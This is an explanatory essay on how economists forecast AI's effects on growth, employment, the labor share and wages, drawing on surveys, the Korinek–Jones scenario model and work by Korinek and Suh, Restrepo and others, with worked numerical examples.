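Economists expected guaranteed jobs to keep the most people in the labor force but liked the idea least, mainly because they thought much of the work would be unproductive. The public's economic forecasts differed only modestly from theirs, so the gap in support for guaranteed jobs probably comes from different values or levels of trust in government programs rather than different expectations about AI.

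The question about support didn't specify a scenario, so economists were presumably choosing policies for the moderate change they thought most likely. Several doubted that retraining could keep up with rapid progress. The 72% support for retraining is therefore a poor guide to what economists would recommend if progress were rapid.

### Disagreement about effects

The two imaginary economists in the first section agreed about what AI would do to jobs but disagreed about how likely cheap AI was. Real economists seem to be closer to the opposite. Karger and colleagues measured how widely the forecasts of 2030 growth varied and divided the variation into four parts:

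- 79% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 16% was disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario.
- 5% was each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% was disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios were.

Nearly all the disagreement was therefore about AI's effects. This was also true of participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounted for 40% of the variation and disagreement about the scenarios for only 0.2%.

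A simplified calculation shows why disagreement about the effect of rapid progress separates economists' forecasts more than disagreement about its probability. Suppose growth will be 2.3% without rapid progress and 3.3% with it. A quarter of economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Those two probabilities give overall forecasts of 2.37% and 2.50%. Now suppose two economists agree on a 14% chance but expect rapid progress to bring growth of 2.9% and 4.5%, the quartiles of the actual answers. Their overall forecasts are 2.38% and 2.61%, nearly twice as far apart as the first two.

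Persuading a typical economist that advanced AI will arrive soon would not make her expect anything like a singularity. If she were certain that the rapid scenario would happen by 2030, her growth forecast would rise from 2.5% to 3.3% and her participation forecast would fall by less than two points. To change her mind about the economy, people would have to persuade her that firms will adopt AI quickly and that displaced workers won't find other work.

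Part of this disagreement could still be about AI, because two people who imagine the rapid scenario may picture different machines. The result also seems to conflict with the survey of Anthropic's staff and the public, who differed mainly over AI's progress. But those groups were much further apart on progress than Karger's groups, whose average estimates of the chance of the rapid scenario all fell between 13% and 18%. A similar dispute, over whether AI that automates AI research would transform the economy, prompted a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, described in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025).

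### Dates for AI that beats top professionals

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also forecast when AI would outperform professionals who are better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to beat these professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as they do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

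Experts gave a 25% chance that the AI would arrive by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, but both forecasts assume that it arrives this century, which readers often overlook. With an 80% chance of arrival this century, the overall chances are about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the panel's other answers. In February, its median expert gave a 20% chance that the rapid scenario, which includes capable robots as well as superhuman office work, would happen by 2030. Yet the panel's date for a 20% chance of AI that needs no robots is nine years later. This suggests that many respondents understood "rapid" as something weaker than its description.

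### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

Respondents may have relied too much on past growth. The survey showed charts of historical data next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled forecasts towards the past. All four groups gave a median overall growth forecast for 2030 of 2.4% or 2.5%, almost exactly the recent average. In the economists' defense, US growth did not jump to a permanently higher rate when electricity, cars or computers arrived, and people had exaggerated hopes for some of those too. The past is probably a good guide to 2030, because firms have little time to reorganize by then. It is a weaker guide to 2050 in the rapid scenario, because none of those earlier technologies could do most of the work of inventing the next one.

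Other answers also suggest that economists discounted the rapid scenario. In their median forecast, people would use generative AI for only 62% of working hours in 2050, twenty years after AI became better than the best human minds and no more expensive. Law, habit and a preference for human service could explain some of this. But the forecast of 55% workforce participation also implies that most adults would still have jobs or want them, even though robots could do the full range of factory work. Some respondents wrote that they expected robots to fall short of the scenario's description. A few took the scenario very seriously, though the medians don't reflect this. One economist's range for 2050 ran from the end of the economy to growth of 20% a year.

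AI has also progressed quickly since the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that every forecaster it tracked who changed their AGI date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

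The slow scenario now looks unlikely, at least for mental work. It has AI rarely solving difficult problems in 2030, but AI had already solved long-open mathematical problems by late 2026. Suppose we rule it out and divide its 39% between the other two in proportion to their original chances:

P(rapid) = 14.0 ÷ (14.0 + 47.4) ≈ 23%

The true figure should probably be higher, because evidence against slow progress usually also favors rapid progress over moderate progress. The main reason for caution is that AI could fit the description of rapid progress in mental work while household robots still struggled. But even at 23%, economists' conditional forecasts imply growth of only about 2.8% in 2030, up from 2.5%. Expecting faster AI progress changes their outlook much less than changing their view of its effects would.

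The panel's February answers fit this. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, twice the median in the original survey, but expected growth of only 3.0% if it happened, slightly less than the original group did. The two samples differ, so events may not fully explain the higher probability.

### Explosive growth or almost none

Some economists consider growth of around 30% a year possible, which would double the economy in less than three years. They start from the fact that a country can build machines much faster than it can add workers. Under a common textbook assumption, doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but doubling machines alone raises it by only about a quarter because there aren't enough people to run them.

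If AI and robots can replace workers, a country can expand its workforce by building more of them. Suppose $100 of automated factories, computers and robots produces $40 of output a year, owners reinvest half of it, and 5% of the equipment wears out. The stock of equipment then grows by 15% a year, and output grows at the same rate because there is no shortage of workers to limit it. AI that also does research would make each machine more productive and speed up growth further. Karger and colleagues report that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed these arguments in 2024 and gave explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor. They also listed regulation, physical limits and failures to control AI as reasons it might not happen.

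The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most tasks it could affect were of low value or too hard to automate reliably. The basic calculation multiplies the share of work that firms hand to AI by the saving on that work. With invented figures of 5% and 14%, the gain is 0.7% over a decade, or 0.07% a year. This method guards against the common mistake of assuming that an impressive technology must have a large effect, even if it is cheaper at only a small part of what people do. But Acemoglu's inputs were for near-term adoption, and AI has improved greatly since 2024. If firms handed over 40% of work and saved 40% on it, the same calculation would give about 1.6% a year.

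The two sides disagree most about how much work will still need people. Suppose people must still do some of today's work at today's speed, while AI makes the rest almost free. If people must do half of the work, output per person can at most double, which is growth of about 3.5% a year over twenty years. If they must do a tenth, it can rise at most tenfold, or about 12% a year. Growth of 30% a year for twenty years would multiply output per person by 190, which is possible only if people are needed for no more than about 0.5% of today's work.

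Lasting explosive growth would therefore require an economy that hardly needs human workers. Respondents' forecasts seem to reflect this. About a quarter of the economists expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 47%, compared with 58% for the other economists. Among superforecasters the figures were 30% and 59%, though only ten of them expected such fast growth.

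## How would the gains by 2030 divide between wages and capital?

In the next few years, AI is more likely to take over part of the work than nearly all of it, and ordinary people's gains will depend on how the extra income divides between wages and returns to capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this division for the United States up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Anthropic has an interest in how people see the results, but the paper includes every equation and parameter value, so other economists can rerun the model with their own assumptions. The paper presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

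### Output from tasks

In the model, the economy consists of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task consists of many instances, such as one review of one contract. Either labor or capital performs each instance, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Capital means everything from buildings to the computers that run AI. Total output, Y, combines the output of all the instances, yᵢ:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

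Here ωᵢ is each instance's share of total spending before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of work with another. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, which simplifies the formula to:

Y = 1 ÷ Σ(ωᵢ² ÷ yᵢ)

Suppose building houses involves only two tasks, design and construction, with equal shares of spending. If each has an output of 0.5, Y is 1. Doubling the output of design raises Y only to 1.33, and even unlimited design would raise it only to 2, because the amount of construction stays the same.

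An elasticity of 0.5 also determines how spending responds to prices. If the price of design halves relative to construction, builders use about 41% more design for each unit of construction, but their spending on design falls by about 29% relative to their spending on construction. When AI makes some work cheap, spending therefore shifts towards work that is still expensive, and people do much of that work. This shift is the main protection for workers in the model. Economists call the work that remains a bottleneck a "weak link", and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links.

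The figure of 0.5 comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates fall both below and above one. If the true value were above one, spending would shift towards the automated tasks and workers would lose more. According to *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, most estimates of the related elasticity between capital and labor across the economy are well below one.

### Adding AI

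Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest work in jobs such as construction, cleaning and driving, which AI doesn't directly affect in the model. The cognitive group is broad and includes nurses. But Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the website accompanying the paper, gives nursing as an example of a less exposed job that displaced programmers might move into.

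A scenario depends mainly on six assumptions:

1. How much of the economy's work AI can do or help with. The starting figure for mid-2026 is 14%, estimated from how people use Anthropic's Claude at work.
2. How much of that work people actually do with AI. This starts at 10%, so AI is involved in only about 1.4% of all work.
3. How much more productive AI makes each instance.
4. Whether AI does the instance alone, which turns it into work for capital, or assists a worker.
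5. How many new tasks for people appear for each task that AI automates.
6. How hard it is to find work in the other group. In normal times, an hour spent looking there is worth about 17% of an hour spent looking in one's own group.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
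| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of searching in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

The next table gives the results. GDP, incomes and wages are percentages above or below what they would be in 2030 without AI.

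| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total labor income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
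| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds the equivalent of ten months of ordinary growth over about four years. In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. GDP in that scenario grows by an average of about 3.7% a year over the five years to 2030, close to the 3.3% that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected if AI progress was rapid. In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 8% a year, far more than most of those economists expected, and unemployment is within the 10–20% range that Amodei warned about.

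The extreme scenario requires AI's share of all work to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. The starting figure is probably too low, because the Claude data are from late 2025 and leave out tasks that few people used it for. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

### Why workers as a group barely gain

Suppose the economy would produce $100 in 2030 without AI, of which workers would receive $60 and owners of capital $40. In the extreme scenario it produces $132.40:

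Workers: $132.40 × 0.452 ≈ $59.80

Owners: $132.40 × 0.548 ≈ $72.60

The labor share falls by about a quarter while GDP rises by about a third, so total labor income barely changes. Multiplying the labor share by GDP puts labor income 0.3% below its level without AI. The results table puts it 0.5% above that level because Korinek and colleagues added up wages and employment directly. Either way, capital owners receive practically all of the gain.

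Workers' share of the extra income shrinks as AI becomes more powerful. Based on the figures in the table, they receive about 22% of it in the modest scenario, 10% in the substantial one and 1% in the extreme one.

The model doesn't specify who owns the capital. If households received the extra $32.60 in proportion to their holdings of company stock (described in the first section), about $28 would go to the richest tenth and 36 cents to the bottom half. This is a rough illustration, since capital income also includes rent and the earnings of pension funds and foreign investors.

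In the extreme scenario, total wages barely change, but cognitive workers as a group lose about $12 for every $100 the economy would have produced without AI, and other workers gain about $12. Cognitive jobs pay less, and there are 21.5% fewer of them than in mid-2026. Workers in other occupations gain because a larger economy needs more of their work and few people can move into those occupations quickly. In Anthropic's example, faster design and permitting would lead to more building projects, which would raise builders' wages.

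By the tests in the first section, an accountant who keeps her job would do nearly as well as in mid-2026, earning only slightly less, but clearly worse than in a world without AI, where her wages would have grown. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Their model does not include a government to make this transfer.

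### How quickly firms can add capital

When AI takes over work from people, firms need more computers and other equipment. If suppliers can provide it quickly, the price of using capital stays about the same. If they can't, owners of existing capital can charge more, and they take part of the gain that would otherwise have gone into wages. All income goes to either labor or capital, so for fairly small changes:

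0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the price of capital = rise in productivity

In the substantial scenario, AI raises the economy's productivity by about 3%, based on the same kind of calculation as Acemoglu's in the previous section. GDP rises by 8.3%, mostly because firms also increase their capital by 13.8%. If the price of using capital didn't change, wages would rise by 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5%. In the model without unemployment, that price rises by 4.6%, so wages rise by only 1.9%. If the price rose by more than 7.5%, wages would be lower than without AI.

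Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of using capital leads to 3% more capital. They adapted this from *Uneven Growth* (2022), in which Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argued that automation increases inequality by raising the returns to wealth. The long-run figure in that paper is equivalent to about 6%, which Korinek and colleagues halved because an economy takes decades to adjust fully. Even 3% is more than people would provide in five years if they saved at historical rates. Korinek and colleagues argue that it is reasonable because much of the new capital is computing power, which companies can finance worldwide and build within a year or two. If chips or electricity ran short, the assumption would be too favorable to workers.

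The next table shows how much this assumption matters in the extreme scenario. The two income columns are calculated from GDP and the labor share, so they differ slightly from the earlier results.

| Extra capital if its price rises 1% | GDP | Average wage | Labor income | Capital income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | −17% | +78% | 41.2% |
| 3% (main case) | +32.4% | +9.7% | 0% | +81% | 45.2% |
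| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | +7% | +82% | 46.9% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | +17% | +82% | 49.1% |

Owners' total income is nearly the same in every row. When capital is hard to add, they earn a higher return on a smaller stock of it, so workers bear almost the entire loss from slow investment. The conclusion that workers break even in the extreme scenario therefore depends on how easily this kind of capital can be added, which nobody has measured. Even in the substantial scenario, the average wage ranges from 1.6% below its level without AI to 5.6% above it.

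More powerful AI is not necessarily worse for workers than weaker AI. Korinek and colleagues also modelled a case in which AI is as capable, widespread and productive as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers as often and makes it as hard for them to change occupation as in the extreme one. AI also creates no new tasks for workers, and capital is hard to add. GDP then rises by 7.2%, but workers lose an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would be without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the gain in GDP, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technology that displaces many people for a small saving "so-so" automation.

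The bottom row of the table shows why standard economic models are optimistic about wages in the long run. If capital earns more than usual, investors build more of it until the return falls back to normal. Owners then earn no more than before on each dollar invested, so the whole productivity gain goes to wages. But workers' share of income can still fall as wages rise. It is only 49.1% in that row, because the economy uses 82% more capital and owners earn the normal return on all of it.

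This long-run result holds only if people still have work that machines can't do as cheaply and investors can produce more of every kind of capital. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek distinguishes computers and robots, which firms can keep making, from land, raw materials and perhaps energy, which may become more valuable. If land grows scarcer relative to everything else, its owners can keep part of the gain indefinitely.

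Even if both conditions hold, AI might keep taking over new tasks before investment catches up. Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and capital accumulation, and found that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024).

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

When demand for cognitive work falls, firms can cut pay or lay people off. Pay usually falls slowly, because employers review it about once a year and seldom reduce it. In the main version of the model, pay moves halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would have a job. Until it reaches that level, firms lay people off.

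People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in both groups but mostly find it in cognitive work. In normal times, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a new job cross to the other group. Anthropic's figures for the substantial scenario imply that 25 of every 1,000 workers have to leave cognitive work by 2030, of whom 18 have moved into other jobs by then and seven have not.

Changing only the speed at which pay adjusts gives very different versions of the extreme scenario:

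| Time for half the pay gap to close | Cognitive wages | Cognitive unemployment | Total unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pay adjusts at once) | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 year (main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| About 2.4 years | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| About 7 years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

Total labor income changes by less than 3% in all four cases, so the speed of adjustment mostly determines which workers bear the loss and in what form. If pay adjusted at once, Amodei's warning about unemployment would prove wrong, but more than half of all workers would be paid far less than they would have been without AI. Measuring harm to workers therefore requires tracking wages in exposed occupations as well as unemployment.

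Average wages can also be misleading because they count only people who have jobs. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI, but when people without work are included, total labor income is only 0.5% higher, as the results table shows.

### What the public's answers imply

The survey of 10,980 US adults described earlier also included questions that correspond to the model's assumptions. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of eight listed tasks by 2030, from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They expected people to use AI for about 40% of the work it could do, and expected it to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third. They also expected around half of AI use to replace workers, and thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

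Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 respondents who answered all five questions about 2030. The median results are GDP 8.6% higher than without AI, unemployment of 4.6% and a labor share of 57.2%, all close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranges from gains of about 3% to 19%. Anthropic reports that around 10% of respondents have views in line with the extreme scenario.

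These figures come from the model, not from respondents' own forecasts, and the match with the substantial scenario depends partly on how Korinek and colleagues translated the answers. They took six of eight tasks to mean that AI could do 71% of cognitive work, but the median cognitive worker in the survey expected it to be able to do only 27% of their own. With 27%, AI could do about 17% of all work in the economy, less than in the modest scenario. The survey also did not ask about new tasks, the supply of capital or how fast pay adjusts, so every run used the substantial scenario's values for these.

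### Forces outside the model

The model assumes that everything the economy can produce will be bought. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, points out that people who lose their income normally spend less, so other people lose their jobs too. The model can't produce this effect, so its unemployment figures could be too low. It also omits the extra spending from building data centers, which would reduce unemployment. The British government's scenarios, described earlier, included both possibilities.

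Individual workers probably face larger losses than the model implies. In the model, everyone in a group earns the same wage, so a laid-off accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as other electricians. Studies of displaced workers find that those who get new jobs typically earn 10% to 20% less than before, and that those who change occupation lose the most. Some economists who reviewed the paper, by contrast, doubted whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

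Politics could change both the size of the gains and how they are divided. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, mentions opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development, either of which would slow adoption. The model also leaves out any new taxes or benefits that a government might introduce as unemployment rose. Brown reports that workers' share of income had already reached a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. The model starts from the conventional figure of 60%, so the size of the fall it projects is more informative than the final level.

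Critics disagree about whether the model understates or overstates growth. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the economy larger, which increases research budgets. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the yearly growth of ideas only from 1.67% to 2.02%, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues account for AI that improves AI by assuming larger productivity gains, but those gains can't feed back into faster progress, so the model can't produce an intelligence explosion. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE, a different model of AI automation, produces surges in growth more easily than they expected.

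Other economists think the extreme scenario is too fast. Nolan describes an essay in which Ben Moll (a coauthor of *Uneven Growth*) and Alex Imas reject forecasts of double-digit growth within a decade. They note that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would require growth of 16.6% a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years if it continued. Moll lists several things that would have to go right, including much faster adoption than in the past and enough demand for the extra output. The extreme scenario reaches 15.4% only in its final year, so it doesn't require such fast growth to last 15 years, but it does require very fast adoption. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones, a coauthor of the model, expects AI capabilities to keep growing very fast but to add only modestly to economic growth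 in the medium term.

Robots are the omission that matters most for which workers gain. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they don't model rapid advances in robotics. In the extreme scenario, builders, drivers and cleaners earn a third more than they would without AI because the economy needs more of their work and only people can do it. If capable robots arrived before 2030, they would begin to compete with the only large group of workers whose wages rise in that scenario.

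## What happens to wages if machines can do nearly all work?

An employer who cares only about cost won't pay a person more than a machine costs to do the same work equally well. Office workers will probably face this limit on wages first, and capable robots would extend it to builders and cleaners. Suppose a machine can do a bookkeeper's job for $5 an hour, including electricity, repairs and the rent on its chips. A bookkeeper who asks for $6 will lose the job. If the machine's cost halves every year, the most she can charge is $2.50 after one year and about 63 cents after three.

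The ceiling applies to a task, so she can escape it by moving to work that machines do badly or expensively. Under full automation, when machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well as people, she has no such work to move to. Whether this makes her poorer depends on what 63 cents will buy. If machines make everything and all prices fall as fast as the cost of machines, it will buy what $5 buys now. If the prices of the things she needs fall more slowly than her wage, she becomes poorer.

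### What could keep the ceiling high

A shortage of computing power would help workers for a while. If the chips that do bookkeeping could instead earn $40 an hour designing drugs, an accounting firm would have to pay $40 an hour to rent them, so bookkeepers could charge up to that much. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh model what happens when AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks but the chips to run it don't exist yet. At first, people keep doing the tasks and the few chip owners earn very high returns. As firms add chips, wages fall until people have left those tasks altogether. Further investment then raises wages in the remaining work, and the chip owners' unusually high returns disappear.

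People may refuse to hand some work over to machines, even when machines could do it, because they want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, but also give reasons why this preference might fade. Human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer, and robots may become difficult to tell apart from people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for live music or sport, where people pay partly for a human performance.

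Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh consider a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible in a world where machines could do everything after 20 years. The government would not need to intervene until year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but output would eventually be a tiny fraction of what it could have been.

Bottleneck tasks that only people can do could raise wages enormously, but only while there are enough of these tasks to keep people busy.

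### Comparative advantage

Economists who doubt that people will run out of work often appeal to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 60 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine is better at both, but it gives up three reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If a meal trades for one report, the person can cook for an hour and trade the two meals for two reports, instead of writing only one. The machine's owner gets each meal for one report instead of three.

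This works however good machines become, as long as machine time is limited and has other uses. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses the common comparison of people facing advanced AI to ants facing people. Some argue that even with a gap that large, the stronger side could gain from trade because its time is valuable.

She might even get a very good price for her cooking. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one usually does both kinds of work, and its own costs set the price. A meal would then trade for three reports, so an hour of cooking would earn her six reports.

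But six reports take the machine only six minutes. If machine time rents for $50 an hour, she can earn at most $5, and if the rent falls to $6.25, she can earn at most 63 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that she does at least as well by trading as she could with only her own time and property, but that may not be enough to live on, especially if demand from data centers raises the price of land and energy. Hiring her also takes some machine time. If instructing her and checking her cooking took seven minutes of it per hour, nobody would hire her even if she worked for free.

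In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) considered how superhuman machines might lead to a "Malthusian destiny", in which people earn barely enough to survive. They also used simple models to study a "singularity" in which machines come to dominate human labor. They found that even then, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate the losers with taxes that don't discourage production.

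### Wages that rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, production requires many different tasks, and machines can do a growing share of them. The table applies their formula to an invented economy with nine machines for every worker. Each machine does as much of an automated task as one person could, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the previous section's model. The table shows output and wages relative to an economy without machines.

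| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Until machines can do about 70% of tasks, workers gain by concentrating on the rest, which are now more valuable. After that, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and at 90% the wage is back where it started. More machines would prevent this. With 99 machines per worker, the wage at 90% would be about 30, because workers would again be scarce compared with machines. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if machines never take over every task.

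Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2% a year indefinitely. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output later grows by 18% a year in both cases. In the fourth case, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but many hard ones remain. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

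After full automation, a worker earns what she could produce without any machines. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, this is about 64% less than she earned at the beginning.

In their model, if some hard tasks always remain, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and collapse if the rate stays above 18%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that capital in a highly automated economy produces half its own value every year. If it produced a quarter, the rates would be about 3% and 5.5%.

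Wages do worse if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. When the owners of such a resource receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even in the slowest of the four cases. Wages do better if AI also speeds up research, because new technology makes people more productive too. Wages can then start rising again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't combine them in one model, so they can't say which would be stronger.

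### A shrinking share of a growing total

Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and the arts. Computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may still do some supplementary work without computers, but only because they charge less than the computing power would cost.

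From then on, output is roughly what people produce plus what computers produce. Suppose workers start with $60 of income and the owners of computers with $40, and computing power grows by 20% a year.

| Year | Workers' income | Owners' income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $40 | 60% |
| 10 | $60 | $248 | 19.5% |
| 20 | $60 | $1,534 | 3.8% |

The labor share falls towards zero even though nobody's pay falls, and pay can even rise. Restrepo also considers AI whose research makes people and computers more productive by the same proportion. If this adds 3% a year to the output of both, workers' income reaches about $108 in year 20, but the labor share is still 3.8%.

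Restrepo proves that total wages would never fall below their level before advanced AI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. Individual wages could still fall, so programmers could lose while nurses gained. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in a real AI-free zone would also need land, buildings and tools, whose owners might earn more by renting them to AI companies.

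That assumption explains much of the disagreement with Korinek and Suh. In Restrepo's model, workers have no computers before AI arrives, so their wages can't fall when computers can run without people. Korinek and Suh's model starts with many machines that are useless without people, so wages start high and can collapse. Their starting point is closer to the real economy, so Restrepo's proof shouldn't reassure people who want to keep their present wages.

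The share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If so, those computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and their total computing power would have to double another 16 to 23 times to match eight billion. But AI may need far less computing power than a brain does for the same work, as computers already do for arithmetic.

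Restrepo expects wages to change gradually if a shortage of computing power limits automation, because firms will automate a task only when they have chips to spare. If software is the obstacle, a group's wages could drop suddenly when someone finds a way to automate the last task that only they could do.

### When workers build the AI

Most of these models treat AI as capital. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, assume instead that workers produce it. They divide workers into those AI can replace, those needed to build AI, and others, such as nurses, who do neither kind of work. While firms are switching to AI, a replaceable worker's wage equals the price of AI that does the same job, so the wage falls as AI improves.

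Suppose the three groups are equally large and equally important in producing ordinary goods, and only the builders can make AI. By the time AI is four times as productive as when firms first adopted it, Jackson and Kanik's equations give these results:

- Total output is 16% higher.
- Builders earn 86% more.
- Nurses and similar workers earn 16% more.
- Replaceable workers earn 54% less.

Retraining some of the replaceable workers as builders would raise their pay but would not reduce the ratio between the two groups' wages, which depends only on how AI is made and how productive it is. If replaceable workers can also help build AI, their wages eventually start rising with output, but if AI takes over that work too, the gap keeps widening.

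The model contains no capital, so all income goes to workers unless a single company monopolizes AI. It is most useful for a period when AI companies still depend on scarce specialists. If AI could also do the specialists' work, the gains would go to the owners of whatever remained scarce, such as chips, energy or land.

### Two savers

Once most income comes from capital, people's incomes depend mainly on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that ownership would also become steadily more concentrated. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. If robots can use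 the tools, returns no longer have to fall, and this check on inequality would disappear.

The first step in the argument uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. As wages became less important, the US income figure would rise towards the wealth figure and probably pass it. This is because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy. Company shares are distributed much more unequally, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9.

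The second step is compounding. In this invented example, one saver has $100,000, earns 20% a year and reinvests half of those earnings, so her wealth grows by 10% a year. The other has $1 million, earns 25% and reinvests four-fifths, so his wealth grows by 20% a year.

| Year | Smaller saver | Larger saver | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 |
| 20 | $673,000 | $38 million | 57 |
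| 40 | $4.5 million | $1.5 billion | 325 |

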